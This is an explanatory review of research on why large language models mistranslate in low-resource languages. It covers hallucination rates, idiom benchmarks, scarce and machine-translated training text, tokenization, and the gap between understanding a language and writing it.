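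Newer models still make errors of meaning, though the best make few. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines only translations that looked unusual, all from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Missing text was the most common major error, followed by wrong religious terms. Grok 4.3 left out or cut short 48 passages and mistranslated religious terms in 19 cases. GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind in this set.

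### Why readers do not notice

Readers can spot a grammatical mistake such as "the sun are setting" without looking at the original. A wrong translation is harder to notice when it is grammatical. If a model translates a sentence about a trembling chin as "the sun is setting", the only clue for a reader without the source is that the sentence does not fit the rest of the story.

A translation can read as natural English and still be wrong, so readers can't judge its accuracy by its fluency. Across the models that Chelombitko and Hämäläinen tested, 98.1% of the unaided translations into English were well-formed, but the linguist accepted fewer than 5% of those by Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest model in the study.

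Translations into the four Uralic languages were less fluent, and only 72% were well-formed text in the right language. Every model scored between 2.0 and 5.4 on chrF++. Human translations of other sentences scored about 9 to 11, so the models' translations were less like the correct text than an unrelated sentence would be. A native speaker would see at once that something was wrong, but someone who asks for a translation into Udmurt usually cannot read it.

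Asking another model to check the result may not help. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had native speakers and language models rate Bashkir text written by other models. Their ratings correlated moderately for grammar and coherence, at 0.33 to 0.46. For the correctness of the language, the correlation was only 0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

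### How often the errors occur

Hallucinations, or translations that depart from the source though they may read fluently, look extremely common in one set of figures. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested 17 models on the HalloMTBench benchmark and found hallucinations in 33% to 58% of translations for nearly all of them. For ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B, the figure was 84%. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) have published a much larger collection of examples in *HAT*, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages.

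The rates are high because Alibaba's researchers built the benchmark from sentences that had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. They began with about 4 million English sentences and had four models translate each one into one of 11 languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other models searched these for hallucinations, and linguists checked the results. The benchmark contains 5,435 confirmed cases, or about one for every 3,000 translations. The 17 models then translated the source sentences from these cases. In the full data, the hallucination rate was highest for texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24%.

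That lower rate does not measure the errors in this section either. The benchmark covers only languages with plenty of text, such as French, Arabic and Vietnamese. It counts text in the wrong language, untranslated text, repetition and invented additions, but not ordinary wrong words, such as "tomatoes" in place of "cucumbers".

The effect of selection is easier to measure in another study of Pali, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026). A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 translations, but the researchers had deliberately included many that seemed likely to be wrong. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 2.9% of the whole collection had major errors. The figure for errors of any severity fell from 18.1% to 12.2%.

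Rates also vary widely with the language and the model. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports rates well above 10% for older systems in some low-resource directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both Icelandic versions of the science questions, but when Ingimundarson and colleagues checked samples, they judged 55% of the items valid in one version and only 20% in the other. The gap suggests that the instructions or later checks matter too, although the annotators disagreed considerably about the worse version and not all of the flaws were wrong words.

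These figures don't measure how often current models get ordinary words wrong in text messages, news reports or hospital letters, because they come from literary Uralic sentences, ancient Pali scriptures and Icelandic exam questions. Measuring the everyday rate would require translating random samples of everyday text and having speakers of each language check the translations against the source.

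## Why are idioms harder, and does a larger model handle them better?

A model can translate every word of an idiom correctly and still get the meaning wrong. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Moroccan Arabic. A man with "dough in his belly" is hiding something, and someone "cut from a tree" has no family. The words are ordinary, so a larger vocabulary does not help unless the model also knows the expression.

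### What translating an idiom requires

Khan and Akter (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, use an Urdu sentence about a woman who hears sudden news. The literal translation is that her hands and feet swell up, but the idiom means that she panics. To translate it, a model first has to recognize the phrase as an idiom, or the English reader will think she has swollen hands. The model also has to interpret the idiom correctly, because a guess based on the words might be that she was tired from walking. Then it has to determine from the context whether the phrase is literal, as it would be in a hospital letter about an allergic reaction. Finally, it has to produce suitable English. "She got cold feet" also mentions feet and implies fear, but it means that she backed out of a plan.

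When Khan and Akter asked Gemini-3 only to translate the sentence, it translated it as "Her hands and feet swelled up." When they asked for natural expressions that preserve the cultural meaning, it wrote "She suddenly became extremely nervous." The model had evidently learned something about the idiom but did not use it when given the plain request.

Khan and Akter also tested the first step separately by asking models to copy out the idiom from each sentence. Gemini-3's answers had a 67% word overlap with the correct ones. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, reached 57%, slightly ahead of the 53% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral 7B reached only 6%. This is a rough test because the idioms average about seven words and the sentences about ten, so a model that copied the whole sentence would share many words with the correct answer.

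Models probably default to word-for-word translation because they favor likely wording. "Hands", "feet" and "swell" are common words with common translations, so a literal translation is the most probable one unless the idiom appeared often enough in the training text for the model to learn its meaning. Models have fewer chances to learn each idiom in a language with little text. In earlier research cited in *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models did much better on idioms with direct English counterparts.

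### Which idioms do models know?

The broadest recent test of idiom understanding is MIDI, a collection of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects by Almheiri and colleagues. They class Chinese, Japanese and Russian as high-resource, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic as mid-resource. They class the other twelve, including Yoruba, Kazakh, Tamil and Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra), as low-resource. Native speakers wrote a sentence that uses each idiom figuratively and, where this made sense, another that uses the same words literally. Each idiom also appears in short dialogues, making 8,378 contexts in total.

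The model receives one of these contexts and selects the phrase's meaning from four options: the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning, and a wrong version of each. All four are written in the language of the idiom. Random guessing would score 25%.

Two further tests are meant to separate memory from reasoning. In one, the model is given the idiom without any context and has to pick its figurative meaning. In the other, it is given the idiom in context along with an English definition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The models date from 2023 (Mixtral) to late 2025 (GPT-5.2).

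| Model | Main test, all languages | No context, high-resource | No context, low-resource | Context and definition, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 97.8 | 84.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 96.4 | 67.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.6 | 38.6 | 56.9 | 77.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 57.5 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 71.4 | 43.4 | 73.7 |
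| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 70B | 44.0 | 43.5 | 34.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.2 | 49.7 | 22.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.8 | 50.3 | 23.7 | 31.7 |

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only six points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Gemma 3 27B scored almost as high as Gemini in high-resource languages but dropped 29 points in low-resource ones.

Gemma's score of 67.3% is probably higher than the share of these idioms it can interpret. Each question has four options, two of them literal, and the correct answer is the figurative meaning. A model that ruled out the literal options and picked at random between the other two would get about half the answers right without being able to interpret any of the idioms. If Gemma did this for every idiom it couldn't interpret, it could interpret only about a third of them. The same calculation gives about 68% for GPT-5.2 and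 85% for Gemini.

With a definition and context, Gemma's score rose to 91.2%, so its main difficulty was not knowing the idioms. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 77.8%. The definition was in English but the options were not, so a model could fail here because it could not read the options well enough to find the match.

### Does size explain the differences?

The number of parameters does not predict how the models rank. Gemma 3 27B beat Llama 3.3 70B by more than seven points in the main test. DeepSeek made its R1 distillation by training Llama 3.3 70B further on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. The distillation has the same number of parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but scored almost 20 points lower. Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, so we cannot use the two best results to judge the effect of size.

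Some of the lower scores are also doubtful. In a later experiment, Almheiri and colleagues retested the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, and it answered 97% of the questions about Vietnamese dialogues correctly. In the main test, it got only 23% of all Vietnamese questions right, although half of them were about the dialogues. For Qwen3 4B, the two figures are 80% and 23.5%. Almheiri and colleagues do not explain the difference. The scoring in the main test may have missed correct answers from some models, which could also explain why Llama 3.3 70B did so badly on high-resource idioms without context.

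The main test is therefore poor evidence of how far small models lag behind large ones. The high scores are more reliable because no model could reach them by guessing. They show that a 27-billion-parameter model can come within five points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the whole test.

That overall score averages over large gaps between languages. Gemma got 81% of the Kannada questions right but only 24% of the Yoruba ones, which is no better than guessing. Gemini scored 88% in Kannada and 80% in Yoruba. Both languages are low-resource by the researchers' definition, but Kannada is the language of a large Indian state and probably has much more text online than Yoruba.

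### Literal uses

The models did much worse when a speaker meant an idiom literally, answering 45% of those questions correctly on average, compared with 62% of the figurative ones. The gap was widest for some of the best models in the languages they perform best in. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 scored 97.0% on figurative uses and 35.2% on literal ones.

Almheiri and colleagues suspect that models default to the figurative reading of a known idiom because training text mostly uses it that way. To test this, they gave each model an idiom without context and had it choose between the idiom's figurative and literal meanings. Both answers were correct, so the choice shows the model's default reading. The next table compares these defaults with accuracy in the main test.

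| Model | Chose figurative meaning without context | Accuracy, figurative uses | Accuracy, literal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 96.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 84.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1% | 76.3% | 45.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 48.9% | 50.8% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 70B | 47.5% | 48.0% | 38.8% |

A preference for the figurative reading may explain the errors of the best models. Mixtral had no clear preference for either reading and did best on literal uses, which supports this explanation. But the DeepSeek model also had no preference and did badly on both literal and figurative uses, so avoiding the preference does not by itself make a model good at reading context.

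Flawed questions do not explain most of these errors. Native speakers of nine of the languages answered a sample covering 10% of the idioms and got 94% right overall and 89% right on literal uses. On the same sample, the best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% and the best open one 72%. The gap was especially large for literal uses in Russian, where native speakers got 98% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30%. Some questions are flawed because the annotators wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so the literal option does not always suit the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. This may partly explain why models did better on dialogues than on sentences.

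Literal uses also help explain why, in the main test, GPT-5.2 answered about 91% of questions correctly in the mid-resource languages but only 66% in the high-resource ones. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the mid-resource training text may be cleaner, and point out that those languages have fewer literal questions. The Vietnamese set has none because its idioms had no plausible literal use.

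The mix of questions explains only a small part of the mid-resource languages' lead. If each group had equal numbers of figurative and literal questions, GPT-5.2 would score 87% in the mid-resource languages and 66% in the high-resource ones. Nearly all of the lead comes from the literal questions, of which GPT-5.2 got 77% right in the mid-resource languages and 35% in the high-resource ones. On figurative questions, it scored about 97% in both groups. The mid-resource literal questions are all in Indonesian or UAE Arabic and may simply be easier, so the result is not good evidence that models understand idioms better in languages with less text.

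### Pushing a model towards memory or reasoning

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to improve two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, by changing their internal calculations as they answered. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers recorded these numbers for questions that call for reasoning and for questions that call for memory, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

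direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

They then added a tenth of this difference to the model's numbers at one layer to push it towards reasoning, or subtracted a tenth to push it towards memory. This technique, called activation steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points in low-resource languages and 0.1 to 0.7 in high-resource ones. Pushing towards memory often helped slightly more than pushing towards reasoning. A direction calculated from MMLU-Pro, a general test of academic knowledge, worked about as well as one calculated from the idioms. Almheiri and colleagues take this as a sign that memory and reasoning work together, with the model recalling the possible meanings and then using reasoning to choose between them.

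That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Most languages had about 100 idioms, so a one-point gain in the test without context means about one more correct answer. The researchers also reported results for the best of 15 or more layers for each language and task, which may favour lucky results. The worst layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average and by 6.7 in one case.

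### From understanding to translation

MIDI tests whether a model can recognise the correct meaning among four options, which is easier than writing a translation. To build the dataset, Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 draft the dialogues, giving it the idiom's English meaning for the figurative ones, and native speakers corrected the drafts. In Yoruba, Minangkabau and UAE Arabic, the drafts were "almost unusable", and the native speakers rewrote nearly all of the text. Yet GPT-5.2, a later version, chose the correct meaning for 87% of the UAE Arabic questions and 73% of the Minangkabau ones, though only 52% of the Yoruba ones. The two versions may differ, but the contrast fits the generation bottleneck that Alastruey and colleagues describe, in which models understand a language better than they can write it.

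Most tests of idiom translation avoid this problem by having the model write English. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested translation from Hindi, Persian and several better-documented languages in *Exposing the Cracks*, with 200 sentences for each direction. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (perfectly). For Finnish, Japanese and French, these ratings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with linguists' ratings. COMET's correlations were only 0.32 to 0.57, so an ordinary quality score is a poor guide to whether a translation conveys an idiom's meaning.

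In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score over all directions rose from 1.2 with 7 billion parameters to 1.6 with 14 billion. Scores rose from 0.8 to 1.3 on Hindi, from 1.1 to 1.7 on Japanese and from 1.5 to 2.1 on French. The larger model still scored lower on Hindi than the smaller one did on French. The newer Qwen3-8B also scored 1.3 on Hindi, so newer training made up for having six billion fewer parameters than the larger Qwen2.5 model.

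A lack of text does not explain all the differences between languages. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.6 on Finnish and 1.2 on Persian, though Sun and colleagues class Finnish as the better-resourced language. The sentences for each language come from different collections, so the Finnish idioms may be more obscure.

### Literal translations of Moroccan idioms

R'baiti and colleagues tested 19 models and translation systems on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic, alone and in sentences. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each English translation from 1 to 5 for how accurately it conveyed the meaning. A 2 is mostly incorrect, and a 3 conveys the general meaning but leaves out important details. Gemini's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the average ratings of three native speakers.

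In a second test, the language models chose between two English translations, one that conveyed the meaning and one that was word for word, so guessing would score 50%. NLLB-200 could not take this test because it only translates. Atlas-Chat is a family of models built for Moroccan Arabic.

| Model | Translation rating, alone | Translation rating, in a sentence | Correct choice, alone | Correct choice, in a sentence |
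|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.13 | 3.82 | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 44.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.18 | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| Atlas-Chat 27B | 2.37 | 2.87 | 37.6% | 51.4% |
| Atlas-Chat 9B | 2.25 | 2.76 | 39.2% | 52.5% |
| Atlas-Chat 2B | 1.67 | 1.86 | 40.7% | 55.8% |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 1.45 | 1.62 | – | – |
| NLLB-200 600M | 1.35 | 1.37 | – | – |

Atlas-Chat improved much more between 2 and 9 billion parameters than between 9 and 27 billion, where it hardly improved at all. In the second test, the smallest version did slightly better than the largest. In another family, AceGPT, the base model with 13 billion parameters translated idioms in sentences slightly worse than the one with 7 billion.

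Even the best models often chose the word-for-word translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly for fewer than 40% of the expressions when they appeared alone. Some answers may have been marked wrong because the model did not reply with a single letter, but the other wrong answers were literal translations, since that was the only other option. The test may also overstate the models' ability, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggested many of the expressions, and idioms unfamiliar to those two models were less likely to be included.

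The low scores for NLLB-200 fit an older finding. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) lists advantages of general language models over translation-only systems, including less literal translation of idioms, but reports that fine-tuning on parallel text weakened most of them. Small language models do not always have the advantage on idioms. In Khan and Akter's tests on Urdu script, Mistral 7B scored 0.56 on xCOMET, compared with 0.64 for Google Translate and 0.77 for Gemini-3.

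### How often do models translate word for word?

Ye and colleagues counted literal translations directly, though in languages with more text. Their benchmark, G-IdiomAlign, uses Wiktionary definitions to match 18,785 pairs of idioms with similar meanings across nine languages. When they asked Qwen3-8B for an equivalent idiom in another language, 60 of the 189 usable answers they checked were word-for-word translations. When the prompt included the idiom's meaning, 6 of 189 were.

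They also gave models four options: the matching idiom, a word-for-word translation, an idiom that shares a key word, and an idiom with the opposite meaning. The table shows how often some of the models picked the word-for-word translation. "Other" covers languages such as Finnish, Polish and German.

| Model | Into Chinese | Into English | Into other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 24.8% | 28.5% |
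| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.1% | 27.8% | 40.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.1% | 27.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 31.0% | 56.0% |

Qwen3-8B chose the word-for-word translation more than twice as often as the correct idiom when the target was one of the other languages. The DeepSeek and Qwen figures are for versions that answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, DeepSeek's rate fell only to 37.8% and Qwen's to 52.5%.

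Ye and colleagues describe the problem as worst for low-resource target languages, but German, Polish and Finnish all have far more text than Yoruba or Minangkabau. The rates for Yoruba and Minangkabau could well be higher. Some of the supposed errors may be reasonable choices, since human judges found only 65.5% of a sample of the Chinese and English pairs fully equivalent.

Models tend to choose the literal meaning in these translation tests, whereas the best models on MIDI tend to choose the figurative one. The instructions may be part of the reason, since being asked what a phrase means, unlike being asked to translate it, is a clue that the answer is not obvious. R'baiti and colleagues found some support for this when they added six example translations to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating for idioms in sentences rose from 3.18 to 3.89, even though none of the examples contained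 an idiom from the test.

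## Why does a larger model still fail in a language it partly understands?

Larger models usually translate better, but even very large ones make mistakes in languages they partly understand. Researchers have proposed several causes. A model may have been trained on too little text in the language, or on poor machine translations. It may have to process the language in small fragments of words. It may also represent the right concept internally but fail to express it in the right language. More than one cause can contribute to the same wrong word, and adding parameters helps with some causes more than others.

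### Too little text

A language model learns a word by predicting it in many sentences, so it has very little to learn from when a word is rare in a small language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists the sizes of two collections of web text for pretraining, FineWeb for English and FineWeb2 for other languages. The last column of the table shows how many times a word would appear in each language's text if it made up one in every million words.

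| Language | Words in the collection | Appearances of a one-in-a-million word |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 trillion | 18.5 million |
| Swedish | 35.7 billion | 35,700 |
| Tamil | 1.9 billion | 1,900 |
| Swahili | 570 million | 570 |
| Javanese | 140 million | 140 |
| Zulu | 72 million | 72 |
| Upper Sorbian | 15 million | 15 |

If an Upper Sorbian word appears in only fifteen training sentences, a model might learn that it names a vegetable but not whether it means "cucumber" or "tomato". A model with more parameters can store more of its training data, but that data still has only fifteen sentences containing the word.

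Some of the missing text exists on paper. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, about 720 million of them from books digitised by the Yiddish Book Center. mC4, a large web collection used for pretraining, has only about 300 million words labelled as Yiddish. But few small languages have a comparable library of scanned books.

Scarcity of text cannot fully explain these failures. Some languages with almost no parallel text translate well because they resemble a larger language. Scarcity also does not explain why a model can interpret a word when translating from a language but fail to produce it when translating into that language.

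### Machine-translated and mislabelled text

A web collection may contain much less of a language than its label suggests. Developers sort web pages with programs that guess the language, and even a low error rate can fill a rare language's collection with pages in a much more common one. For example, a crawl might find 10 million pages in a common language and 1,000 in a rarer, related one. If the program assigns 0.1% of the common language's pages to the rarer one, it adds 10,000 wrong pages to the 1,000 right ones, so about 91% of the collection is in the wrong language.

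*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the collection of the same name, reports that text in a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's data. The developers listed words that are common in each language but rare in others, then looked for documents that contained none of them. Such documents made up more than 10% of the total in roughly a third of about 1,900 languages. The developers added a filter to remove them, but older collections may not have one.

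Katz and colleagues examined the 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. The rest were mostly fragments, pages in several languages and small Yiddish sites. They recognised machine translations mainly by web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, so they probably missed some translations without such addresses.

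An older study, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the problem is widespread. It matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations, using web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. On average, translated sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in four languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

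Sentences that appeared in eight or more languages also tended to be worse translations, scoring 6.2 points lower on an automatic estimate of quality than those in only two. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of these translations. Many of the sentences came from simplistic advice articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which someone had probably written in English to attract advertising and then translated in bulk. The quality estimates cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the conclusion about small languages is indirect. It also does not apply to languages that no translation system supported at the time.

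Kunz tested how training on machine-translated text affects small models with 125 million parameters. One group was trained on English that Gemma 3 27B had translated from 24 other languages, and a comparison group was trained on ordinary English web text. Working in English allowed the use of reliable tests, although developers mostly translate from English into other languages.

The translated text had a smaller vocabulary. A 100-megabyte sample of ordinary English contained about 836,000 different words, counting every spelling separately, while the translated samples contained 351,000 to 611,000. All the models trained on translations were worse at predicting ordinary English. In the larger version of the experiment, which used a gigabyte of text, the model trained on ordinary English gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher score about 75% of the time. The models trained on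 a full gigabyte of translations did so 69% to 74% of the time.

Translation does not explain all the differences, because the texts also covered different subjects. But Gemma translates into English much better than into a small language, so translated text could do more damage in the languages that most need extra text. Translations can still be better than no extra text, and earlier research cited by Kunz found that adding them improved models for Indian languages.

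Removing the bad translations is difficult. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors often fail when the text covers a new subject or comes from an unfamiliar translation system, particularly in low-resource languages.

### Words in pieces

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed list of them. Developers usually start the list with single characters or even smaller units. They then find the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, add it to the list as a new token, and repeat until the list is full. Common English words become single tokens early, while words from a rare language may remain split into short fragments.

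Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. When Alastruey and colleagues expanded it to 256,000 using text from about 1,500 languages, the average sentence in a test of 212 languages went from 80.7 tokens to 44.8.

Fragments make a word harder for the model to read because it has to work out the meaning from pieces that may mean nothing by themselves. They also create more chances for mistakes when the model writes. If a word has six pieces and the model has a 95% chance of choosing each one correctly, it will write the whole word correctly only about 74% of the time. A mistake in the fourth piece may produce a word that starts correctly but doesn't exist.

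Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measure how well a tokenizer covers a language with the Token Activation Rate (TAR):

TAR = number of different tokens in a sample of the language / number of tokens in the model's list

For example, the Qwen3-4B tokenizer used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens to split 3,000 Arabic sentences, a rate of 1.63%. A low rate means the model has to build all the words in the sample from a small set of pieces. The rate depends only on the tokenizer and the sample, so despite its name it does not measure activity inside the model.

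Qian and Scherrer then compared these rates with translation quality in 22 language pairs, using 3,000 sentences per pair. They added the rates of the two languages in each pair. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly all models, and quality dropped in the pairs that included them. In 14 of the 15 systems, counting the chat and reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp separately, the correlation between the combined rate and COMET was between 0.47 and 0.72. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in chat mode, at 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 22 pairs.

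These correlations do not show that poor tokens cause bad translations. A language with plenty of text online tends to get more tokens, because the tokenizer's sample contains more of it, and the model also gets more training in it. Either could improve the translations. Qian and Scherrer treat the rate mainly as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which most developers do not publish, and they say that their study does not establish causes.

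The rate is only a rough stand-in for a language's share of the training text. Qian and Scherrer checked it on two models whose developers disclose the mix of languages, using ten languages for each. The rank correlation between the rate and the share of training text was 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM. But in BLOOMZ, Gujarati had a higher rate than Tamil (2.30% against 1.73%) with only about a seventh as much training text. The samples also come from different sources, including TED talks and Swiss government documents, and a sample with longer or more varied sentences will contain more distinct tokens.

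Other differences between languages also matter. Chinese and French both have high rates, but the models translated Chinese into French less well than French into Italian. Many of the models did worse when the two languages had less similar grammar.

An experiment by Alastruey and colleagues gives stronger evidence that tokens matter. They trained two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of text for the same number of steps, one with the original tokens and one with the extended list. The table shows each version's chrF++ scores by the amount of parallel text in the language other than English.

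| Direction and tokens | High | Mid | Low | Extremely low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, original | 39.0 | 17.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| From English, extended | 41.2 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Into English, original | 54.1 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Into English, extended | 54.8 | 39.1 | 33.6 | 33.1 |

The extended token list improved translation in every group, and it helped more when the model translated into the other language. Some of the gain may have come from training on more text, since each training step covers more words when words are split into fewer pieces. The extra tokens also add parameters to the model. Even with the longer list, translations into low-resource languages scored only 16.7, so word splitting is probably a minor part of the problem.

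### The right concept in the wrong language

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model writes in a low-resource language in two stages. In its middle layers, it finds the right concept in a form that depends little on the target language. In the last few layers, it turns that concept into a word in that language. If the second stage fails, the model gives a wrong answer even though it had the right concept. For instance, a model asked to translate the Spanish *gato* into Marathi might arrive at "cat" and then write the wrong Marathi word.

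The researchers looked for the missing concepts with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally turns the numbers from its last layer into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer:

probabilities at layer i = softmax(W × norm(hᵢ))

hᵢ is the list of numbers that layer i produces, and "norm" rescales it. W is the table the model uses to score every token at the end, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The most probable token shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped at that layer. For words of several tokens, the researchers added the token the model finally chose to the text and repeated the calculation for the next one.

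The test used 400 content words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Two models translated each word from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, making 108 language pairs. One was Aya-23, which Cohere trained to follow instructions in 23 languages, and the other was Llama 3.1, which officially supports eight. Both have 8 billion parameters and date from 2024.

A middle layer counted as correct if it produced the right word in any language except the source language. The final answer had to be in the target language. The researchers then calculated how much of the failure came from the second stage:

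share of failures = (words correct in a middle layer − words correct in the final answer) / words wrong in the final answer

Suppose a model finds the concept for 300 of the 400 words but translates only 160 correctly. In 140 of its 240 wrong answers, it found the concept but failed to produce the right word, so the second stage, between the middle layers and the output, accounts for 58% of the failures.

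The second stage accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. Its share was especially high for languages with little text, reaching 91% when Llama 3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi. When translating into German or Portuguese, both models usually completed the second stage, and failures to find the concept made up more of the remaining errors.

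The source language mattered too. Aya-23 had little training in Telugu and found the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words, compared with 85% of the Spanish ones, so most of its errors from Telugu came from not understanding the word. Across all language pairs, 49% of the correct answers in Llama 3.1's middle layers were in English, and 31% in Aya-23's. Most of the others were in languages with plenty of text.

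The method probably exaggerates the role of the second stage. It counted the middle layers as successful if a correct word appeared in any of several layers and any of about 35 languages, but it checked the final answer in only one layer and one language. The lists of correct words also came from Google Translate. If a list for Marathi or Amharic left out a valid synonym, a good translation would count as an error even though the English word in a middle layer counted as correct.

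The two stages are also not fully separate. Aya-23 found the right concept for Spanish words 33 percentage points less often when translating into Amharic than into English. If the middle layers completely ignored the target language, the two rates would be about the same. Bafna and colleagues also caution that they tested only single words. In a sentence, a model has to choose forms that fit the grammar and context, which makes it harder to decide what a correct middle layer would look like.

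The hypothesis plausibly explains some errors in full translations, such as the Turkish words in Tatar. A model may have the right concept but fail to produce the Tatar word for it. Bafna and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Writing is harder than understanding

A model may understand a sentence by guessing from a related language, but when it writes, such guesses often produce the wrong word or ending. Alastruey and colleagues measured this generation bottleneck in about 1,560 languages using the Bible, the only text available in so many languages. They tested on the Gospel of John because it differs most from the other three gospels, though about 30% of its verses still closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible.

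When translating from English, all the existing models in the comparison produced translations of nearly random quality for all but about 300 to 400 languages. For many of the remaining languages, the models could still interpret text to some extent but wrote almost nothing that resembled the correct translation. They fail at roughly the point where parallel text other than the Bible runs out. By the project's count, only 268 of the languages have at least 40,000 parallel documents, and most of the rest have little besides a Bible.

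The test has several weaknesses. The models had probably read the Bible during training, which should have made their scores too high. But Alastruey and colleagues did not adjust the instructions for each model, so some models may have failed to recognise the name of a language they could write. Some translation-only systems had no code for a language, so they had to use the code of a related language they supported. The Bible's language is also old and formal, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models translate text messages or news.

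Human ratings of more varied text show the same gap. The best existing systems averaged 1.61 on the project's five-point scale when translating from languages with more text into languages with less, and 2.69 in the opposite direction. The lower average is below the rating for a translation with an important mistake. The averages cover 18 and 15 translation directions, respectively, and may involve different languages, so the size of the difference is approximate.

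The gap remains when the source language isn't English. When Alastruey and colleagues replaced English with another well-documented language as the source, their 8-billion-parameter model translated into a given language about as well as before. But its translations out of a language were often worse when the target was another language instead of English.

### What more parameters can change

A larger model seems better at putting a known concept into the target language. Bafna and colleagues repeated their experiment on four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The right concept appeared in its middle layers about as often as in the small model's, but its final answer was right more often. The second stage, putting the concept into the target language, still caused a large share of the remaining errors.

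Tests of whole sentences fit this result. In the Omnilingual MT comparison, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3's chrF++ score by 10.6 points for translation from English into low-resource languages, and by 5.8 points in the other direction. But the larger model still scored only 23.7 when translating into low-resource languages, compared with 60.2 into high-resource ones.

More parameters may also help a model learn from a few examples. Alastruey and colleagues trained translation models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by the same method, and the smallest did worst on the hardest languages. However, the average score across all languages rose from 33.5 at 1 billion parameters to 36.2 at 3 billion, and only to 36.7 at 8 billion. One possible reason is that the 3-billion-parameter model had already learned most of what it could from the available text.

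A larger model may split words into tokens no better than a smaller one does. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 use the same token list, so they split a Zulu word into the same pieces. The larger version may be better at combining those pieces, but the evidence is mixed. In the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3, the correlation between token coverage and quality was 0.66 with 4 billion parameters and 0.54 with 30 billion. In the older Qwen2.5, with 32 billion, it was 0.67.

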